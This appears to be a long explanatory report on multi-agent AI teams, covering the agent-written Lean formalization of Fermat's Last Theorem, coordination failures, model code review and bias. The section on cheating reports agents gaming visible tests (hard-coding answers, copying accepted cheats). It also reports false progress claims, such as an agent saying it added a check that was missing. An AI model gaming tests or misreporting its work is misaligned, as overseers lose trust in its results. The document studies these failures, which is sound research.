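With this system, six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, a topic in machine learning, in 13 days. They wrote 151,000 lines, more than the team of 30,000 agents wrote, and ran on two people's monthly subscriptions, which cost about $400. Chen and colleagues warn that the books differed and the models were newer, so the saving may not come from the graph. Producing this much text doesn't require a large team. Chen and colleagues cite Josef Urban, whose single agent wrote 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, although that material was at undergraduate level.

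### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has led a project to formalize a proof of the theorem since 2024, with £1 million in funding for five years. The proof relies on so much other mathematics that the current phase assumes many results from before 1990 without proving them.

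In August 2026 Anthropic's agents formalized all of it. Several earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents in those attempts made some progress at first, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory whose members helped build Prove2Me, adds that they repeated one another's work. About 7% of the finished proof came from the failed attempts, not counting lines that software had generated automatically.

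The company then switched to Prove2Me. Dozens of agents started early on 7 August and proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on 17 August, about 11 days later. Within seconds, the platform marked every statement that depended on it as proved, including the theorem itself. The agents had written about 6 billion tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib, the main community library that the proof builds on. The final version uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that the output tokens would have cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model.

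Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the project. People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes told the agents what to do first. Before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement at about ten in the morning, corrected it, and by one o'clock had proved the whole branch that depended on it. On the tenth day, one agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that another had expected to take weeks, mostly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part.

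The Next Web argues that the platform made the difference because the agents and the model stayed the same. Anthropic also credits Prove2Me, but doesn't say whether the failed attempts used the same model or had as much time. The harness was also new, and the agents could reuse work from the earlier attempts. The before-and-after comparison is still good evidence that the shared graph helped, because the graph addresses exactly what had gone wrong.

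It is weaker evidence that the proof needed many agents. DAPLab argues that a proof this large is too much for any single agent, but a lone agent could also take lemmas from the graph one at a time, as with the merchant's letters. If the team had three dozen agents, a lone agent working at the same pace would need more than a year, so the team's main advantage may have been speed, as with Bun.

The agents also followed a proof that had been in print for three decades, and they adapted code from two human projects in 106 of their files. They had to find thousands of smaller steps, but the literature already contained the main ones. Buzzard writes on his blog, which The Next Web quotes, that the formalization follows the early literature on the proof and "adds nothing".

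### Checking 13 million lines

Nobody can read 13 million lines, so confidence in the result depends on the checking. When Prove2Me marks a statement as proved, it has checked that statement's proof only against the lemmas it directly uses, so it could miss circular reasoning. If one agent derived Lemma A from Lemma C and another derived C from A, both proofs might pass, although neither lemma would actually have been proved. That evening, one of the agents told the staff to describe the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

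Over the next two days, Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. Two outside tools also accepted the proof, including a separate version of the kernel written in Rust. Buzzard compiled the code himself and had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the hundred or so lines it found and concluded a trick was extremely unlikely.

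He had reason to look, because in September the security company Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of the same theorem, only a few lines long, that Lean accepted. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains the trick. If a program asks for one character at an extremely distant position in a piece of text, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole text. Together, the two results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and one can prove anything from a contradiction.

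The bug was outside the kernel. Exploiting it requires an instruction to trust compiled code, which Lean then lists as an extra assumption. Anthropic's proof has only the three standard assumptions. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days, but it shows why a team should check the list of assumptions as well as whether Lean accepts the proof.

A correct proof of the wrong statement is a more common danger. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements faithfully expressed the intended mathematics. On Prove2Me, a person therefore has to approve each project's main theorem, definitions and milestones. To help people who can't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the original statement translates the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics so they can compare the two. Nobody needs to check the thousands of intermediate lemmas, because a badly stated lemma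 either helps to prove the main theorem or is useless. The statement of Fermat's theorem is easy to check because it fits on one line and matches the version already in Mathlib.

The kernel doesn't check whether a proof is well organized. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the work, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files matched one in another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appeared in over 300 files. The graph helped agents find existing theorems, but each agent still wrote small helper lemmas in its own file. This duplication is probably one drawback of letting agents work separately. It also makes the proof laborious to maintain. After an update to Lean and Mathlib, 5,672 of the files needed individual repairs.

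### A thousand agents

In November 2026 Anthropic had a much larger team prove the theorem again, without Prove2Me. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, calls this a toy experiment. One lead agent was told to divide the problem among 999 helpers, which were told to expect work from it and to ask if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own virtual machine with Lean and Mathlib but no internet access. The agents combined their proofs through Git and used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

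| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Starting material | the theorem, earlier attempts, files from two human projects | 60 statements and their definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, 47 proved lemmas |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | database and Git |
| Guidance during the run | occasional priorities from people | automatic reminders of the time left |
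| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |

The November team was about nine times as fast, used a third of the tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. We can't credit these gains to the number of agents, because the model and almost everything else also changed. The starting material probably mattered a lot. The 60 statements were the theorem and 59 milestones toward it, so the agents began with an outline of the proof. The definitions, which had caused the worst trouble in the textbook project, were also ready-made. The 47 lemmas came from the August proof, and Anthropic may have chosen them because they were especially hard or useful.

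The token counts suggest that many of the thousand agents were idle much of the time. Together they wrote only about three times as many tokens per hour as the dozens of agents in August. Some were presumably waiting for Lean to compile or for another agent to finish a lemma. The two models may also have run at different speeds.

The November run also qualifies the lesson of the failed attempts. A team evidently doesn't need a platform designed for mathematics, at least with a newer model and a list of milestones. But the agents in that run still shared a record of which tasks were taken and which were finished, much as programming teams do.

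Anthropic also tried teams of 100 agents, all on one shared machine. More than half of those runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. These failures explain why each of the thousand agents got its own machine, but they are weak evidence of how well 100 agents would have done with a machine each.

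## How agents misunderstand one another

The agents that proved Fermat's theorem could build on one another's lemmas because Lean gives every statement one exact meaning. Most teams exchange instructions and reports in ordinary language, and two agents can understand the same sentence differently without either noticing. Even an unambiguous instruction leaves a worker many decisions that nobody thought to mention.

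### Decisions that nobody wrote down

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued that such decisions make teams of agents too fragile for serious products. (Yan works at Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin.) Yan's example is a team building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one worker for the moving background and another for the bird. The first worker misreads its assignment and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game, and another agent then has to fit the two together.

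A worker can misunderstand its assignment even if it receives the user's original request. By the time the orchestrator divides the work, it has usually had a long conversation with the user and has often looked things up, and any of those details could change what an assignment means. Yan therefore wanted agents to share their full traces, the records of everything an agent has read, written and done.

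Even full traces don't help if the workers run at the same time. Two workers may both know they are making Flappy Bird and still produce a bird and a background in different styles, because each had to pick a style before it could see the other's choice. As Yan put it, "Actions carry implicit decisions". Cursor's planners had the same problem when they built three separate packages for SQL. Yan advised letting one agent do everything in order, with another model condensing its history when the context window fills up.

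The next day, Anthropic published its account of the Research system, in which the workers only read. They therefore rarely make the incompatible choices that agents writing one program do, so the two articles conflict less than they seemed to. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, drew this distinction between reading and writing in a post summarized by Plushcap. Yan had also noticed that Claude Code's helper agents usually just answered questions and left the writing to the main agent.

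By April 2026 Cognition had put teams of agents into its own product. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still recommends that only one agent write, but now lets others advise it. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and it works best when it has seen none of Devin's earlier context. This is surprising because Yan had earlier told developers to share everything. Yan explains that a reviewer without the history has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and that models reason better when their context is short.

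Devin can also manage a large job by dividing it among child agents, which stretches the single-writer rule. The managers gave overly detailed orders about code they hardly knew, and assumed that their children could see what they had seen. The children did not pass on discoveries that were important to their siblings. Cognition tackled each problem separately and is still working on all of them. Yan dismisses large groups of agents that negotiate freely as "mostly a distraction", and points out that the browser and the C compiler had a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

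### Sorting the failures

Yan's argument rests on one company's experience. Other researchers have collected traces from many systems and classified the failures. Several later studies start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published in March 2025. Six experts examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks, and revised their categories until they usually gave the same failure the same label (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The group then had a language model label further traces in the same way.

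MAST sorts failures into fourteen kinds in three groups: badly specified tasks and roles, misalignment between agents, and faulty checking of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses this taxonomy, lists how common they are. It presents the figures as rates among its own agents, but they are the same as those in MAST's original chart. In the first group, agents repeated finished steps (15.7% of failures) or disobeyed the task's instructions (11.8%). Misalignment accounts for 32.3% of failures, including drifting away from the task (7.4%) and failing to ask about something unclear (6.8%). In the last group, agents stopped too early (6.2%) or approved incorrect work (9.1%).

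Much of MAST describes weaknesses of the models rather than of teams, since a lone agent can also repeat itself, ignore instructions or stop too early. Two kinds of failure clearly need a second agent: withholding information that another agent needs (0.8%) and ignoring what another agent has said (1.9%). These shares are small, but annotators can only label what they see in a trace, so they miss decisions that an agent never mentioned.

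The models in the original study date from early 2025 or before. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The agents worked for different people or companies, sometimes with opposed interests. Each had its own private files and could reach the others only by message. This setup differs from a team under one orchestrator, but many of the tasks were cooperative, and the failures on those tasks should worry anyone who runs a team.

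In one legal task, the lead agent had to write a report on an antitrust case. Other agents listed in its directory had two documents it needed, an expert's report and a spreadsheet of sales data. It never contacted those agents, and it wrote in its report that it had not reviewed the documents because they were "not provided". Agents generally asked for a document when the task named the colleague who held it, but often asked nobody when it didn't. One agent described the others in its directory as having "no role in this deliverable".

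Lead agents also submitted their work before the other agents they had asked could reply, and did so more often in larger teams. No agent in the collected traces went back to a source to check a fact that another agent had reported. Shekkizhar and colleagues labeled the traces largely by machine and say only that these failures occur, not how often. Still, the failures evidently persist in newer models.

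### Two agents with overlapping tasks

A controlled test can measure how much these misunderstandings harm agents' work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two agents different features to add to the same program. Its 652 tasks come from twelve open-source libraries, and people wrote the features and the tests. The features usually require changes to the same code, but they are compatible, which the researchers confirmed by writing a version of each program that contains all of them. Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the program, though it can message its partner at any time. The researchers then merge the two copies and run the tests for both features. For the baseline, one agent adds both.

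Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. On a smaller set of 46 easier tasks, two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three 46.5% and four 30.0%. Some of that decline is expected, because each extra agent presumably added another feature that had to work. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 68.6% for two agents would imply 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were well below that, so larger groups had more trouble coordinating.

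The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not make any model significantly more successful. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. Pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned more line numbers and file names. The agents were much better at agreeing on where each would edit than on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines between them without trouble but never discussed which values their code should use. In the shop's program, this would be like settling who edits which function without mentioning cents or dollars.

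Khatua and colleagues read fifty of the failed traces to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan and then acted as though the partner weren't carrying it out. One agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner replied with the exact place where its code would go. The first agent then wrote its part as if that code would never exist, and the merge failed.

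Broken promises caused another 32%. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had relied on the report because it could not see the first agent's copy. The remaining 26% were simpler communication failures, such as an agent asking which of two approaches its partner preferred and getting no answer.

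Khatua and colleagues conclude that models lack social intelligence. They also speculate that developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with a partner whose work they can't see. Their experiment doesn't test this. An agent working alone also has an advantage unrelated to social skill, because it reads both requests at the start.

### What the agents were missing

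In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) varied what each agent knew about the other. Suppose one developer wants a program to ignore capital letters when it sorts names, and another wants an option to sort in descending order. Both changes replace the same line. If the merged program keeps only one agent's version, the other developer's feature is lost, although one line could easily do both. Mediratta and colleagues call such requests contradictory. Complementary requests need separate pieces of code that fit together, as when one agent writes a lookup function and the other writes the code that uses its result.

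The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests. Cost is the number of tokens, weighted roughly by price, relative to the cost of one agent doing both jobs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| An orchestrator with both requests and a worker for each | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
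| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| The same, but told that the other exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| The same, with a shared file for messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| The same, with messages and the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only contradictory tasks for which separate correct solutions could not simply be combined. The scores therefore show what happens when requests collide, not how often they do. A message file alone did little, while agents that also had each other's request came close to the lone agent. But those agents were also told to solve both problems together, and at 2.74 times the cost, each may simply have done the whole job.

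Most of the pairs' failures came from incompatible work rather than bad programming. In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on contradictory requests, each half passed its own tests, but no way of combining the halves passed both sets. In 92% of the lone agent's failures, by contrast, its code didn't do what the tests required. Letting the agents run the tests raised the lone agent's success rate to 98%, but the unaware pairs' only to 38%. Six other combinations of harness and model, all using models with public weights, had the same large gap on contradictory requests.

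When the agents could message each other, they generally discussed the right things. But they read messages too late or not at all, or they agreed on a design and didn't carry it out. Some pairs agreed on a correct design but still produced a merge conflict because they ordered the same lines differently or used different quotation marks. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to its partner.

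### The price of coordination

Every message also takes time and compute, and the number of possible conversations grows faster than the team. A team of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 28 for eight agents and 496 for thirty-two. Frederick Brooks made this problem famous among programmers with *The Mythical Man-Month*, whose best-known lesson is that adding people to a software project can slow it down.

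Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the same effect in teams of 1 to 32 agents. The teams ran on a version of Kimi K2 and wrote eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. The total number of tokens rose throughout, so it is misleading for Wu and colleagues to call eight the most efficient size. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens to write a program and eight agents use 400,000 between them, the average per agent halves, but the program takes four times as many tokens. This part of the study also didn't measure the quality of the programs, so it can't show whether the extra tokens improved them.

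Brooks proposed organizing programmers like a surgical team, with specialists around a central figure. Wu and colleagues built a team of agents this way, with specialists communicating mainly through a coordinator, and tried it on five applications. It completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older framework that also gives agents specialized roles, but it used four times as many tokens. In a separate comparison with Claude Code, where both used about the same number of tokens, the team completed 85.7% against Claude Code's 82.0% and took a third longer. A lead of 3.7 points on five tasks could easily be luck.

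In a smaller project in February 2026, the programmer kiankyars (2026) had six agents, two each of Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, write a database program modeled on SQLite. Over three days they made 154 commits, and 84 of them (55%) only coordinated the work, by claiming tasks, releasing them or clearing away claims that other agents had abandoned. These commits were surely a much smaller share of the work itself, since a claim is only a small file and the agents also wrote about 19,000 lines of Rust.

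Agents probably abandoned their claims because they often hit the usage limits on their subscriptions. Duplicated code was a bigger problem, according to kiankyars. An agent meant to remove it ran only once, at the end, and stopped halfway. The finished program passed 64 queries from a standard test suite but failed most of a file of more than a thousand, mainly because it didn't support enough of the SQL language. The project went as well as it did, kiankyars thinks, because the agents constantly tested their work against the real SQLite and the parts of the program had clear boundaries.

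### Which failures better organization fixes

Taking turns works well for two agents. On contradictory requests, it raised Opus 4.8's success from 16% to 54% at practically the same cost, as the table shows, because the second agent could see the first one's code. In the six other combinations, success rose from 19% to 60% on average, the same as when one agent handled both requests. Giving each agent a second turn cost much more and did not help. The drawback of taking turns is time. If a hundred agents take turns, most of them are waiting, and the team loses its main advantage, which is working in parallel.

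An orchestrator that knows every request is the more practical arrangement. With Opus 4.8 it came within four points of the lone agent on contradictory requests, although it had to leave all the programming to its workers. With the other models it averaged 46%, compared with 60% for one agent, which fits the earlier evidence that a team needs a strong orchestrator. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as scheduling. A planner gives each agent its own part of the code and fixes the order of the merges before anyone starts, because agents work so fast that a warning about a conflict tends to arrive after the damage is done. This works only if someone knows all the tasks beforehand.

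Instructions can also fix some omissions. Agents that ignore their colleagues will contact them if the task says who has the missing document. But whoever writes the task has to know who has it, and the orchestrator often doesn't. Khatua and colleagues tried to improve their agents' prompts and gained very little.

More information doesn't reliably prevent misunderstandings either, contrary to what Yan's original advice would suggest. When Mediratta and colleagues let agents that took turns see the history of each other's edits as well as the current code, the share of turns in which an agent overwrote its predecessor's work doubled from 15% to 30%. Agents without the history sometimes accepted the existing code and built on it, while agents with the history often compared the other agent's edits with their own request, took them for failed attempts and replaced them. An edit history doesn't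 contain the reasons for the edits, so full traces might have worked better, but the researchers didn't test that.

The most persistent failure is that agents don't act on what they have agreed, but this may become less common as models improve. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that the most capable programming agents set new records for playing with unfamiliar partners in the cooperative games Overcooked V2 and Yokai, though specialized methods still mostly beat them at the card game Hanabi. Weaker models did worse. However, these games have fixed rules and few possible moves, while two agents writing a program can make far more decisions differently.

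## How agents check one another's work, and how the checks fail

A misunderstanding between two agents does little harm if a check catches it before other agents build on the result. Suppose the shop's price function leaves out sales tax. One agent makes the refund page match it, another writes a sales report from its totals, and another writes tests that expect the wrong figures. Correcting the function now breaks the refund page and the report, and the tests fail even though the new figures are right. Lin gives this as a reason to review work during a long run, before small errors become "foundational".

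The earlier formula for an imperfect verifier shows how much the chance of getting a whole program right depends on the verifier. Suppose a program has forty parts, each built on the ones before. A worker gets a part right 95% of the time and redoes any part that the verifier rejects. Without a verifier, the chance that all forty parts are right is 13%. With a verifier that passes 30% of wrong parts, it is 53%, and with one that passes 1% of them, it is 98%.

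### From proof checkers to self-review

The table ranks the common verifiers by how hard it is for wrong work to get past them.

| Verifier | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | a statement or definition that doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Tests the agents can't see | cases nobody thought to test, and mistakes in the tests |
| Tests the agents can see | the same, and code that passes the tests without doing the job |
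| Review by another model | faults that depend on code elsewhere, and mistakes that both models make |
| Review by the agent that did the work | the same, and whatever it has already talked itself into |

When Cursor's staff read the code from the SQLite experiment, they also confirmed that the agents had built the whole database, not just the parts the hidden tests covered.

Tests can be faulty too. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) examined the tests from an earlier study. For one set of problems, the test files defined the checks but never ran them, so 252 faulty programs passed. Once Farrag made the checks run, none of those programs passed.

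The ranking has exceptions, because a reviewer who reads the requirements can think of a case that the tests leave out. Farrag eventually found faults in 79 programs that had passed the best tests available. In at least 29 of those cases, a model had already rejected the program and named the fault.

### How much a model reviewer misses

Current models miss few faults in short programs. Farrag had six of them review small programs in Python and Java, and they accepted only 1.0% of the faulty ones. But they rejected 10.6% of the programs labeled correct, though this fell to 3.7% after Farrag fixed the labels. The pattern is similar for computer chips. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), eleven of twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the faults in single hardware modules, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules.

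A false alarm wastes a worker's time and can damage good work. When Farrag's reviewers rejected a correct program, they usually proposed a fix, and about one in six of those fixes failed the tests or didn't run.

Changes to large programs are much harder to review. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. The best reviewing agent, which ran Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. The rate was 79.6% for bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% for bugs that were found only later. For an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, the overall rate was 47.7%.

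The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that a reviewer can't see in the changed lines. Their performance fell by as much as 25.5% on code from two private company repositories, where only 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source programs. The agents also relied heavily on reading code, and even the best one ran code in fewer than a tenth of its steps.

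*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), another test, reports much lower figures. The strongest systems found about a third of the known defects in 584 real changes, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. The two tests used different bugs, models and scoring, so it is hard to say which is closer to an ordinary project. Either way, a team that relies only on model reviewers will build on many undetected faults.

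### Reviewing work by the same model

An agent is especially lenient with work it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for real software and then rate how likely the fixes were to be correct. When a model rated its fixes in a new conversation, it gave a working fix a higher rating than a faulty one in about 99% of comparisons. When it wrote and rated the fix in the same response, the figure fell to 89%, mainly because it rated faulty fixes too highly.

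Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code had little effect. The bias seems to come from the conversation itself, so an easy remedy is to have a copy of the model with an empty context window do the review, as Cognition does with Devin.

Giving a reviewer an empty context window doesn't remove the mistakes that copies of a model share. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as the failing code of unrelated models. The ratio is probably this high partly because GPT-5 was right in 97% of its judgments overall and seldom made this mistake about other models' code. Most of the other judges also favored their own code, but by much less.

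Pombal and colleagues call this self-preference, though some of it may be repeated error, since a model that misread the problem when it wrote the code may misread it again as the judge. Either way, the result for a team is the same. On another set of tasks, a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Not all models favor their own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that eight of twenty models favored their own, nine were harder on their own, and three were close to neutral. In medicine, by contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

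### Cursor's reviewers

Cursor tried to avoid such blind spots by giving its reviewers different views of the work. Some saw a worker's full transcript, some saw only its output, and others saw only the codebase. A reviewer with the transcript can notice that the worker skipped a step, but it may also adopt the worker's reasoning. One with only the output has to judge the result without seeing how the worker reached it, and one with only the codebase can check whether the parts fit together but doesn't know the worker's instructions. Cursor also tried running reviewers on different models.

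Lin concludes that no single reviewer catches everything, but that several catch more errors together if they miss different ones. Lin compares this to self-driving cars, which can be more reliable than any of their components. But Cursor published no figures for how many errors each reviewer caught, and Lin suspects, without measuring it, that the reviews contributed a lot.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested the idea with 150 known errors. Two reviews by one model found 64 of them (42.7%), while one review by each of two different models found 85 (56.7%). Across three runs, the mixed pairs found 45 to 57% and the same-model pairs 30 to 43%. The best mixed pair still found fewer errors than independent reviews would have. Its two reviews found 56 and 64 errors separately, which would come to about 96 together if they were independent. One of those reviews found as many errors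 as the two same-model reviews combined, so some of the gain may come from having a better reviewer.

Blind spots overlap even among many models. Kohli tested a panel of nine judges, and in about half of the errors that all nine made, they saw a contradiction where most people had not.

Combining several agents' reviews is also expensive. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, it improved detection by up to 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while prompting a single agent to explore more improved it by up to 5.8% at 10% more cost. Pairing agents with people looks more promising. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in the collection, the best agent caught 71.9%, and between them they caught 82.1%. They would have caught 86% if the bugs each missed had been independent of those the other missed.

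A reviewer also needs something to check the work against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that without a written specification, even a reviewer running on another company's model compares code with code rather than with what the user wanted. If nobody told the team that prices should include tax, no combination of reviewers can be expected to notice that the tax is missing.

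### Cheating that passes the tests

An agent that can see the tests can write code that passes them without doing the task. If a test expects order 17 to cost $40, a function that returns 40 whenever it receives order 17 will pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up reward hacking from one another. Vaid preregistered 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each before running it. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked.

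Every agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so it could pass all the tests only by cheating. The instructions forbade altering the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. If an agent couldn't complete the task as specified, it was to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could either report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it.

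In a team, each agent could also read its teammates' code from the previous round in a shared file. The harness usually labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats were marked as accepted and honest work as rejected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents in teams of 4 and 16 cheated. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents that got this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents that didn't get it cheated in 4 of 68. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

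The gap between 94% and 4% doesn't prove that agents copied one another, because some problems may be easier to cheat on and the teammates might all have cheated anyway. Vaid therefore planted a real cheater's code in the file and ran the same problems many times, changing one detail at a time, so that any difference too large for chance must come from that detail. A single accepted cheat in the file raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

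### Rejected cheats spread too

The share of agents that copied an accepted cheat fell from 96% to 68% when they were shown the cheat with a note below it that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater. Most agents also copied a cheat that was labeled rejected in the file from the start. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34%) also cheated.

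A cheat in the file gives the next agent a method that works and a sign that cheating is allowed. The label's effect shows that permission matters. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the method matters too, and rejecting a cheat leaves its method in the file. Deleting rejected cheats might keep the method from the next agent, but Vaid didn't test this.

Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on new problems in the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty file, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of the other agents. As with self-review, most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes in its context window. The rates were then 39% and 32%.

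Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

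This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the planted files because, except around the planted cheater, Vaid didn't randomly choose which agents had cheating neighbors. Of the agents that saw only failed honest programs, 14% also cheated, while none of the agents with an empty file did. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating evidently depends on the task.

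Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When an honest agent used the team chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% still copied one that the file showed as accepted. When there were two warnings and the cheat was unlabeled, only 2 of 80 agents cheated. A note in the file above the honest agent's code had almost no effect.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so cheating is not inevitable in a team. Vaid used only GPT-5.6 Luna in most of the experiments, and mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Every task had a faulty test, so the rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But the experiments show that a weak verifier can do more harm to a team than to a single agent, because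 each cheat it accepts becomes an example for the other agents. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

### Agreement without a reason

Agents also follow one another when they have nothing to gain. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on an experiment published in the journal *Science Advances*. The researchers had described it earlier in a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024).

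Half the agents start with "k" and half with "z", two meaningless options. The software picks an agent at random, shows it what all the others have chosen, and asks which option it supports, then repeats this with another agent. The agents have no memory of earlier turns, get no reward, and are not told to agree.

Let $m$ be the lead of one option, as a share of the group. If 30 of 50 agents support it and 20 don't, $m = 0.2$. In nine of the ten models tested, the chance that an agent chose that option closely followed

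$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. The number $\beta$, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At $\beta = 0$ an agent chooses at random, and at $\beta = 3$ it joins a majority of 30 to 20 about 77% of the time.

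If many agents choose in this way, the new lead is on average $2P(m) - 1 = \tanh(\beta m)$, which is close to $\beta m$ when the lead is small. A small lead therefore grows if $\beta$ is above 1 and fades if it is below. Full agreement requires a larger $\beta$, because an agent breaks away with probability about $e^{-2\beta}$ even when all the others agree. In a group of $N$ agents, fewer than one agent per round breaks away on average only if $\beta$ is greater than $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is about 2 for fifty agents and 3.5 for a thousand.

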